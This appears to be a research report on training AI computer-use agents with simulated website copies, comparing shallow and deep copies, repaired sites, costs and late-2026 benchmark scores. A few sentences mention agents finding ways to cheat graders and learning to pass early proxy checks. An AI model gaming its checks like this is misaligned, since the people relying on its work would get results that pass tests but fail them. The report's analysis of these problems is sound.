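Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, generated 934 test tasks on small artificial websites and listed how such sites differ from real ones. A real shop may have millions of products, while theirs have tens or hundreds. Their sites have no server behind them, so they can't show flight prices that change by the second or let several people edit a document at once. Other copies do have servers and databases, but most still omit much of what happens on a busy site:

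| On a real booking site | In a typical copy | What the agent may fail to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Other guests book rooms at the same time | Only the agent changes anything | To check that the room is still free |
| The bank asks for a code or holds a suspicious payment | Every payment goes through | To stop and involve the customer |
| Pages load slowly or stall | Pages appear almost at once | To wait instead of clicking again |
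| Adverts and cookie notices cover the page | The page is clear | To close them and carry on |
| A session expires or a payment fails halfway | Only errors the builder thought of | To find out what happened before retrying |
| Prices and stock change | Data stay fixed | To notice that the price has risen |

Builders leave some things out of copies on purpose. Kar and colleagues host their generated websites locally and skip animations, which cuts the wait after each action from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds. This made training 30 to 40% faster overall, but an agent that practises at this speed will rarely see a half-loaded page.

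Many of the missing parts are easy to put back. Yuan and colleagues add pop-up adverts, cookie notices and network delays to their sites. A trainer could also have a simulated guest book the last room at the twelfth step of every attempt. This would imitate a busy site that can still be reset.

A copy can be better than the real site for training an AI to handle rare errors. If a payment page fails once in 500 visits, it would fail only about 13 times in a training run of 6,400 attempts that all reach the page. On a copy, the trainer can make the page fail in one attempt out of ten.

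But the trainer has to know about the error first. Fraud checks are especially hard to copy because companies keep the rules secret. A copy can show the request for a security code, but its builder can only guess which behaviour would trigger it. Some features also take too much work to rebuild. *WebHarbor*, for example, replaces some interactive maps and live tickers with static substitutes.

Computer-generated tasks can still include few unusual situations. Only 13 of Yuan and colleagues' 934 tasks involve an irreversible action with no obvious warning. Gemini 3 Pro completed three of the 13, compared with 81% of the tasks with the lowest risk rating. Thirteen tasks are too few for a reliable score, and they may also be harder in other ways, but the result suggests that a good average can hide a serious weakness.

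*WebHarbor* tested four agents on the 15 live WebVoyager sites and on its own copies of them. All four scored higher on the copies, by between 4.4 points (Orchard-4B, a small web agent) and 18.8 points (GPT-5.1). Their ranking stayed the same, so copies may be a fair way to compare agents even when they overstate how well each would do on real sites. Part of the difference comes from blocked visits and outdated tasks on the live sites, so it doesn't show how much scores rise because the copies lack adverts, delays or other users. The difference also varies too much between agents to predict a live score by subtracting a fixed amount.

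### Shallow copies against deep ones

Microsoft's Echoverse study, published in July 2026, tested whether depth matters on real sites. Pandya and colleagues chose two sites from WebVoyager: Allrecipes, which publishes recipes, and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. They trained one version of a 9-billion-parameter model on recordings from shallow copies made for those two sites, and another on recordings from deep ones. The shallow copies had short, self-contained tasks. In the deep copies, an early action changed what the agent could do later. The researchers then tested both versions on the live sites:

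| Live site | Before this training | After shallow copies | After deep copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Pandya and colleagues attribute the result to the habits each copy allows. A shallow copy doesn't penalize needless steps or repeated clicks on a dead button, so the agent can learn these habits and carry them over to the real site. After training on deep copies, the agent got stuck in loops less often, and the number of Hugging Face tasks on which it ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9.

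The test had only 37 Hugging Face tasks, so the 17-point gain is about six more successes. If Allrecipes had around 40 tasks, the drop from 80% to 75% is two more failures. Differences this small could easily be chance. The researchers present the test as evidence that training on shallow copies can be worse than no training, not as an estimate of how much depth helps.

The two sets of recordings also differed in more than depth. They were similar in size but not matched, and the deep tasks had more steps that depended on earlier ones. The agent may have improved partly because it got more practice at long tasks, and a trainer could also provide that practice by combining several simple tasks.

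A second Microsoft experiment supports the idea that good copies prepare agents for the originals. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, built copies of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub and filled them with realistic data. Training on recordings from these copies raised a model's success on the four live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%:

| Live site | Without the copies | With the copies |
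|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |

The percentages fit a total of about 150 tasks, so the model completed about 15 more. The gain appeared on all four sites, despite differences in layout, adverts, loading times and changing content. However, the comparison model had learned from only a small amount of data about other sites, and some of the improvement may come from extra training of any kind. The experiment also had no shallow copies, so it doesn't show whether the depth of the copies caused the gain.

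### Large gains on copies, small gains on live sites

The main Echoverse model was trained on recordings from twelve practice environments. Ten were full applications, including email, banking, health records and lodging. The other two contained many versions of a single kind of control. Training raised the model's average success rate on new tasks in these environments from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4, the much larger model that produced the recordings, scored 80.7%.

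On live sites, the same training helped far less, adding 5.0 points on WebVoyager and 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web with a hosted browser. The Online-Mind2Web gain is about nine tasks out of 300, which could be chance.

Pandya and colleagues favour the explanation that the live tests cover different work from the copies, rather than that the copies were not realistic enough. In WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, agents mostly find information on public sites, while in the copies they mostly learn to change records after logging in. Neither test measures whether an agent has learned to dispute a bank charge, for example.

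To support this explanation, they added EchoForge, a code-hosting application similar to GitHub, to an earlier and smaller training set. The model's score on the live GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. But these percentages match 24 and 26 successes out of 41, a difference of only two tasks. Awadallah and colleagues' larger gain on copied sites supports the explanation better.

Agents trained on the open web can also do poorly on copies. Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B, an older agent trained only on the open web, on six copied applications such as email and calendars. It completed 18.8% of the tasks, while Fara1.5-9B, a newer agent whose training included those applications, completed 71.8%. The agents differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that skill at reading public websites doesn't readily carry over to work behind a login.

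### More attempts or more variety

Once a trainer has built a copy, more recordings from it are cheap. Pandya and colleagues tested how far this helps by increasing the number of recordings from the same environments while keeping their proportions fixed. They ran the live tests without a hosted browser:

| Recordings | Live WebVoyager | Live Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 54.8% | 40.1% |
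| About 20,000 | 55.6% | 37.2% |

The average score on the copies kept rising, though more slowly, while the live scores stopped improving. The fall on Online-Mind2Web is again about nine tasks, too few to show that the extra training did harm. But a trainer who watched only the scores on the copies would have thought the model was still getting better at using live sites.

Adding more environments, by contrast, kept raising both the average score on the copies and the live WebVoyager score, which was highest with the full set. The new environments may also have added more recordings, but extra recordings alone had stopped improving live scores, so variety is the likelier cause. CUA-Gym's experiment, which went from 10 to 80 practice applications, also suggests that variety helps.

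A likely reason is that each copy teaches only a limited number of lessons that apply elsewhere. After a thousand bookings on one calendar, an agent can use that calendar very well, but it may still be unable to use one where dates are picked with spinning wheels.

The two environments for practising single controls address this problem. One has 100 pages with different date pickers, for example for a single day, a range of days or a date of birth. The other has 200 pages with different search filters. Pandya and colleagues trained a model on only these two environments and tested it on kinds of control it had never seen. Success rose from 34.0% to 57.3% on new date pickers and from 62.8% to 84.8% on new filter panels. Practising either kind of control also improved the model's success with the other.

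After practice with two common controls, the same model's score on live Online-Mind2Web, measured without a hosted browser, rose from 29.5% to 34.3%. Training on all twelve environments raised it to 37.2%. The two controls may account for more than half of the total gain, although both results are uncertain because there were only 300 tasks. The model remains far behind GPT-5.4 even in the skill it practised. GPT-5.4 completed 94.7% of the tasks with new date pickers.

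### When the copy itself is broken

In an early version of EchoStay, a faulty guest-count control silently prevented correct bookings from registering. After the researchers repaired the control, the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete rose from 48% to 78%.

Pandya and colleagues then produced new tasks and recordings from the improved site. A model trained on the first version had scored 16.2%, while one trained on the second scored 38.5%. The researchers tested each model on its own version of the site. The second model may have learned more, but its site also had fewer faults. The researchers argue that they can't separate these two effects, because repairing the site also makes new tasks possible.

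Other faults were outside the pages. In the team messaging application, the checking program no longer matched the data, so only 34% of the tasks could receive a valid grade. Correcting the program raised this to 99%.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied such faults on a larger scale. In August 2026 they reported results from 500 artificial websites that a language model had generated. One of their examples is a shop where the agent has to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30:

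1. The list of products shows the mouse at $24.99, but its own page shows $34.99.
2. The "add to cart" button changes the page without storing anything in the cart.
3. No link leads from the product page to the cart.
4. The checking program looks for a placed order, but no button on the site can place one.

Every page of a generated site can look plausible even when faults make a task impossible for any agent. The generated sites averaged 12.4 faults, and only 48.6% of their tasks were possible. After the researchers' system found and repaired faults, the average fell to 3.3 and the share of possible tasks rose to 94.8%. Because the system used the same measure to decide when to stop repairing, the researchers also checked a sample with a separately written program and found 92.9% of the tasks possible. When they replayed some tasks themselves, they could complete 91.7%.

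To measure which faults do the most harm, Zhang and colleagues also put one type of fault at a time back into repaired sites, trained an agent there and recorded how far its success fell. Faulty content, such as placeholder text or an invalid price, was the most common problem in the original sites, but much of it did only modest harm. Missing submit buttons and forms that the agent couldn't reach were rarer but did the most harm. For these agents, being able to finish a task mattered more than whether the page looked right. However, their agent read the page's underlying code, and visual faults might do more harm to an agent that works from screenshots.

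The researchers then tested whether repairing the practice sites helped agents elsewhere:

| Test | Tasks | Unrepaired sites | Repaired sites, reward only at the end | Repaired sites, reward for progress too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of WebArena | 180 | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 500 | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises | 560 | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

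Agents did better after training on repaired sites, and better still when the database was also used to reward partial progress, such as putting the right mouse in the cart. But all three tests are themselves practice environments, so the results don't measure how well agents trained on a copy do on a live website. The agent was also tiny, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and it chose from a list of available actions, so it never had to find a button in a screenshot, which is a large part of what computer-use agents have to learn.

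### Reinforcement learning on the Echoverse copies

The Echoverse results described so far come from imitation. Pandya and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve their main model on five of the applications (banking, code hosting, a forum, lodging and music). Its score rose from 58.8% to 68.0% on 125 tasks it had not practised.

This gain of about 12 tasks suggests that an agent can learn more from its own attempts than it had learned from GPT-5.4's successes. But the test used new tasks in the same five applications, and the researchers report no live scores for the resulting model. In the imitation results, scores on copies kept rising while live scores stayed flat, so this gain can't be assumed to carry over to live sites.

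The checker also looks only for the required change in the database and ignores any others. This is sensible when an agent stars an email while marking it as read, but it could let harmful side effects pass. Awadallah and colleagues require the database to show the intended change and nothing else.

### Are imperfect copies good enough?

Researchers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Yuan and colleagues argue that practice sites without pop-ups, cookie notices and delays end up "systematically overstating robustness". *WebHarbor* reports results that favour copies, but cautions that strong performance on them does not guarantee equal performance or safe behaviour on live sites. Yue of Browser Use argues on similar grounds for training on live sites.

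Other researchers think a copy only needs to get certain things right. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their recreated sites differ from the originals, but say they preserve the functional structure that training needs. Awadallah and colleagues prefer a copy whenever it can support the task, partly because its database makes grading more reliable. Chen and colleagues' DreamGym results also support saving resource-intensive practice for the end, since their agents did best when they practiced in the simulator before moving to the WebShop test environment.

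If missing realism were the main obstacle, gains on copies should shrink by a similar amount whenever an agent moves to live sites. The results are much less regular:

| Project | Gain on its own copies | Gain on live sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues, imitation | 30.6 points | 5.0 on WebVoyager, 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web |
| Kar and colleagues, imitation and reinforcement learning | 13.7 points | 10.6 on Online-Mind2Web |
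| *WebHarbor*, reinforcement learning | 0.9 points | 21.0 on WebVoyager, 23.4 on Online-Mind2Web |

These projects used different models, tasks and starting points, and *WebHarbor*'s reported gains on live sites are too high because its final scores exclude blocked attempts. Kar and colleagues' agent also imitated recordings from live sites before it practised on copies. Even so, judging by the table, how closely practice tasks match the test seems to matter at least as much as how realistic the copies are. Most of *WebHarbor*'s tasks involve searching for information, as the live tests do, while Pandya and colleagues concentrated on tasks that require logging in.

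The small live gains in the Echoverse study are therefore weak evidence that copies are too unrealistic. *WebHarbor*'s large live gains are equally weak evidence that copies prepare an agent to spend a customer's money, because the live tests rarely involve spending any. The tests are weakest at measuring the differences most likely to matter for a purchase, such as fraud checks, failed payments and other customers.

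How useful copies are may also depend on how good the agent already is. GPT-6 Astra passes 86.7% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks according to the database checks, and 95.4% according to a judge model. *WebHarbor* concludes that its tasks are nearly exhausted for the strongest models but still useful for small ones. A developer of a strong model would have to build harder copies or look for the remaining mistakes on real sites.

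Awadallah and colleagues divide the training tasks between live websites and copies. About 60% of their training examples come from live websites, where the agent does things it can do safely without an account. Another 12.8% come from copies, where it can send emails and confirm bookings. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% on the four live sites in their copying experiment, compared with 83.4% for the model trained mainly on copies of those sites. The first model also had far more training data, so its higher score doesn't show that training on live sites caused the improvement.

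A direct test would be to train two identical agents on copies, then give one more practice on copies and the other practice on real sites at the same total cost. Both would then attempt bookings, payments and cancellations on real sites whose owners had agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues came closest to this design, but their agents finished training in a simulated shop.

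## What the limits mean for the speed of training

If real websites restrict practice and copies only partly replace it, agents should learn computer use more slowly than mathematics or coding. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent needs many attempts to become good at a task.
2. Real websites and company systems limit how many attempts it can make.
3. Copies supply only part of the missing practice.
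4. Progress on computer use will therefore be slower than on mathematics and coding, where a trainer can run as many attempts as the computing budget allows.

In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument for expecting delays. Two Anthropic researchers had told him they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Such an agent would do somebody's taxes by collecting receipts, emailing people for missing invoices and submitting the form. Patel doubted this forecast for three reasons. Longer tasks need longer attempts, so an agent may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Developers had no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Even training improvements that look simple in hindsight had taken a long time to get right.

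These reasons would all apply even if every website had a perfect copy where agents weren't blocked and purchases could be undone.

### How many attempts a skill takes

Hard tasks need more attempts than easy ones, because in group-relative training the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build practice environments. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15% in a group of eight attempts, 73% in a group of 64, and 92% in a group of 128.

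A narrow skill may be much easier to acquire. NVIDIA (2026) trained a model on one small application for handling customer-support requests, and its success rate on 20 new tasks rose from 50% to 85%. It still solved every task it had solved before training. In one task, the original model found the right customer and entered the right details, but saved the request with normal priority instead of urgent. After training, it set the priority correctly. But all 20 tasks were in the application it had practised on, so the result doesn't show that it became better at using other software.

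### Practice on mathematics and code

An agent can acquire some of its skill without using websites. When Amazon AGI Lab trained a model on additional mathematics and coding data, with no web tasks, its results on web tasks often improved. In one example, the agent had to find a shop's product reviews in an administration program. The original model kept scrolling and gave up. The model with the extra training was more likely to look for them under "Marketing", then "User Content".

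This is the best evidence against the claim that too little practice on websites must hold agents back. A trainer can produce maths problems almost without limit, and they teach the model some skills that are useful in a browser, such as planning and checking its own progress. But the lab measured the improvement on its own private tests and published only relative gains. It also still trains its agents on copies, so it evidently doesn't regard maths as a substitute.

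One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. This is consistent with Amazon's result, because Amazon compared extra maths and coding training with no extra training, while a lab deciding what to buy compares a maths task with an office task. Maths training can help with web tasks and still help less than practice on office software would.

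### Where real sites limit practice

Live websites limit training mainly by restricting repeated visits to the same site. Div Garg, whose start-up AGI builds website copies, wants thousands of agents to explore a site at once. "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked," he says in The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025). Coding environments don't have this limit. According to Kourabi and Dylan Patel, the systems behind the Chinese model Kimi can run more than 10,000 of them at once.

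A trainer can get around the limit by using many sites, as Bai and colleagues did when they collected 1,800 live attempts in half an hour. This works for looking things up, but it doesn't help an agent that needs a thousand attempts at refunding an order in one company's software.

Once someone has built a copy of that software, attempts are plentiful again. Kar and colleagues ran 1,024 attempts of up to 25 steps each on their generated and recorded sites in about 28 minutes, using eight Nvidia B200 processors. At that rate, it would take about 25 hours to run 54,000 attempts, the number Yang and colleagues collected on live sites. So a shortage of attempts can't explain a delay of years on tasks that a copy covers. Any long delay would have to come from the cost of an attempt, the cost of a copy or the time a real outcome takes to appear.

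### Waiting for pages

After each action, the agent has to wait for the page to respond before it can see the result. Local hosting made this wait, originally about 1.5 seconds, 10 to 30 times shorter in Kar and colleagues' system, but training as a whole became only 30 to 40% faster. These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the original training time went on waiting:

1. Call the share of time spent waiting *w*. Local hosting removed between 90% and 97% of the wait, so it shortened training by between 0.90*w* and 0.97*w*.
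2. If "30 to 40% faster" means that training took 30 to 40% less time, *w* was between 0.30 ÷ 0.97 = 31% and 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 44%.
3. If it means that the system did 30 to 40% more in the same time, then each attempt took 23 to 29% less time, and *w* was between 24% and 32%.

Waiting for the browser therefore took roughly a quarter to two fifths of the time, which would be between 7 and 13 days in a 30-day run. Even if every page had appeared instantly, training would have been at most 1.8 times as fast, because the system would still have had to compute the agent's actions, score the attempts and update the model.

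The share of time spent waiting for pages will differ in other systems. A larger model takes longer to choose each action, so the wait makes up a smaller share of the total. A slow accounting program may take far longer than 1.5 seconds to respond. Trainers can also keep their processors busy with other attempts while one browser loads a page, so some of the waiting doesn't slow training.

### Computing the model's actions

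Producing attempts often takes most of the time in large training runs, according to Amazon AGI Lab. A language model writes its reasoning and actions one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Extra processors allow more attempts to run at once but do much less to speed up a single attempt.

Attempts also vary in length. Suppose seven attempts in a group finish in 5 minutes and the eighth takes 20. If the trainer waits for all eight before updating the model, the attempts use only 55 of the 160 minutes of computing capacity reserved for them, or about a third.

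Instead of waiting for a slow attempt to finish, the trainer can start new attempts and update the model in the meantime. But the slow attempt then shows how an older version of the model behaved. The trainer can correct for this with importance sampling, which gives an attempt more weight if the new version would be more likely to take the same actions, and less if it would be less likely. In an attempt with hundreds of steps, small differences between the versions can multiply into extreme weights. Trainers often cap the weights, which reduces noise but introduces a little bias.

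Long attempts can slow training, as Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of long office tasks, based on simulated delays that an agent would face. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. If each update had to wait for new attempts of that length, 50 updates would take at least 33 hours at Astra's speed and 63 hours at Sol's.

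Long attempts therefore add days rather than years to a training run. The computing they use is a bigger constraint, because it limits how many attempts a developer can afford. The amount of computing needed may be falling, since Astra took about 47% less time per task than Sol and scored higher.

### What copies cost

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that a copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and that OpenAI had bought hundreds to develop and train ChatGPT Agent. At that price, a hundred copies cost $2 million. Barber and Denain collected prices for the other things a trainer needs:

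| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One practice task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells practice environments. Exclusive use of the material costs four to five times as much as shared use.

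The copy can be a small part of the total cost. Suppose a lab buys an ordinary website copy for $20,000 and 300 tasks for $1,000 each, or $300,000 in all. By Mechanize's estimate, the computing would cost another $720,000, so the copy would be about 2% of the total. A $300,000 copy with the same number of tasks would be about 23%.

Coding agents can now write the pages for a few dollars per site, as in Chae and colleagues' system. In the example above, even a free copy would reduce the total cost by only 2%. Having AI models write the tasks and checkers too would save more, but a faulty checker can waste the computing used on its task. Chae and colleagues' reviewers found faults in about a quarter of the checkers they examined.

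A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that everyone will "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning have an AI model write it without properly checking the result. People in the industry named quality control as the main obstacle to increasing production. They found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to supervise, partly because a contractor may secretly let a language model do the work. Graders also need many rounds of revision before agents stop finding ways to cheat them. Spending more speeds up this work less reliably than it increases the supply of processors available for training.

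Coding has a large advantage here because programmers have already published huge numbers of problems together with tests for the solutions. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software. An automated process selected those with a clear description and usable tests, then checked that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. There is no comparable public archive of hotel bookings or invoices with copies of the database before and after each one, so somebody has to invent the customers, the task and the check.

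A lab can reuse a copy to train later models. The tasks stop being useful before the copy does, because stronger models need harder ones, but the builder can often add these to the same copy.

### How much developers are spending

Estimates of spending on training environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's annual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC has a stake in this market because it helped fund a company that builds training environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

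Even $1 billion would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. If copies are holding progress back, the reason is more likely that good ones are hard to make than that they are expensive.

Developers are also moving from single websites to larger practice worlds. The start-up Plato raised money to build simulated jobs, and its backers include Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Google has built a sealed, realistic internet to test and train its agents (Europa Press, 2026, *Google crea un internet aislado y realista*, "Google creates an isolated and realistic internet").

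Legal objections don't always slow this work down. United Airlines sent a takedown notice to Garg's company over a copy of its website that used the airline's name and logo. Garg removed the logo, renamed the site "Fly Unified" and carried on. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in the Star, thinks such copies could violate copyright, though courts may eventually permit them. A ruling against the builders could still make copies scarcer and more expensive.

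### Waiting for real outcomes

Some results take days or months to appear, however fast the computers are. A trainer can start thousands of attempts at once, but the delay still limits how often the model can learn from the results and try again. If each of 50 successive updates has to wait for a company's next quarterly accounts, the run takes more than 12 years.

A trainer can replace slow people, such as the manager who approves an invoice, with simulated ones, but only if the simulation is good enough. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) summarises a talk show's example of an agent that hosts live video streams on Twitch. Real viewers would be accurate but far too slow, so the agent needs a simulated audience to practise with, and that requires a model that can already imitate the way a crowd of people chats.

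The trainer can also reward an early sign of success, such as an invoice that matches its order. The agent then learns to pass that check, which may not prevent a dispute with the supplier two months later.

Coding has this problem too. A program can pass all its tests today and turn out to be hard to maintain next year. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass a task's tests but some reflect better engineering decisions, which the tests don't measure. Mathematics mostly doesn't have this problem, because a correct proof stays correct. Slow outcomes are therefore a stronger reason to expect computer use to lag behind mathematics than to expect it to lag behind coding.

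### Scores at the end of 2026

Agents have nearly mastered OSWorld-Verified, the standard test of shorter desktop tasks. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of it using only the screen, and the best agent of any kind completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, and a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for each, according to Epoch AI. A strict score counts only the tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while a partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passes nine of ten checkpoints in a task gets 90% on the partial measure and nothing on the strict one. Steel.dev lists these results:

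| Agent | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed |

These scores can't be ranked against each other, because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for its run, and OpenAI used only tasks that run offline. In both of the first two rows, though, the agents get most of the way through a long task but usually fail to complete it.

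*OSWorld2.0*, the June 2026 paper that introduced the test, reports that agents lose track of requirements, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checking their work. They seldom fail at basic clicking, and they struggle most when success depends on something the screen doesn't show. More maths practice might help an agent keep track of requirements, but it gives no practice at asking a colleague or noticing a new email.

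Newer models are also not reliable at long professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and Claude Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried both models and four others on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. None of these tests reproduces the tax return the Anthropic researchers had in mind, but they suggest the forecast of reliable agents by the end of 2026 was somewhat too optimistic.

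Progress has still been fast. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the index measures finished work, which an agent can often produce by writing code instead of clicking through a program. This makes it better evidence about remote work in general than about using websites.

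AI seems to be further ahead in mathematics than in office work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The same model missed more than a quarter of the checkpoints in office tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two.

The comparison with coding is less clear, because scores depend on how hard each test is. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 71.2% on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.1, and only 16.6% on another, SWE-bench CLI. The 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam falls between them. A fair comparison would need coding and office tasks that take skilled people equally long and are graded equally strictly.

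### Why the scores don't reveal the cause

Developers change many things between one model and the next, so the scores are not evidence that better copies produced these gains, or that copies were never necessary. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text and other data), reinforcement learning and alignment. In Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, its own Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score, but the two models may differ in size and in every stage of their training.

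Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so the improvements over those 18 months must have come from later training. That training included maths problems and code as well as practice on website copies. Labs also reuse recordings of earlier practice in other stages of training, which makes it even harder to isolate the contribution of any one source.

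A developer can also raise an agent's test score without more training by letting it work for longer. Kar and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent completed 32.6% of Online-Mind2Web tasks when it could take 15 steps per task and 39.2% when it could take 30. When it had eight attempts at each task and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, it solved 68.8%. A customer who wants one hotel room can't let an agent make eight attempts on a live booking site.

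To measure what practice on copies contributes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without that practice, and keep everything else the same. Amazon AGI Lab made this kind of comparison for mathematics and coding data, and several teams have compared small models before and after practice on copies. For a leading model, the second training run would be expensive, and competitors would learn from a published result which practice material is worth buying.
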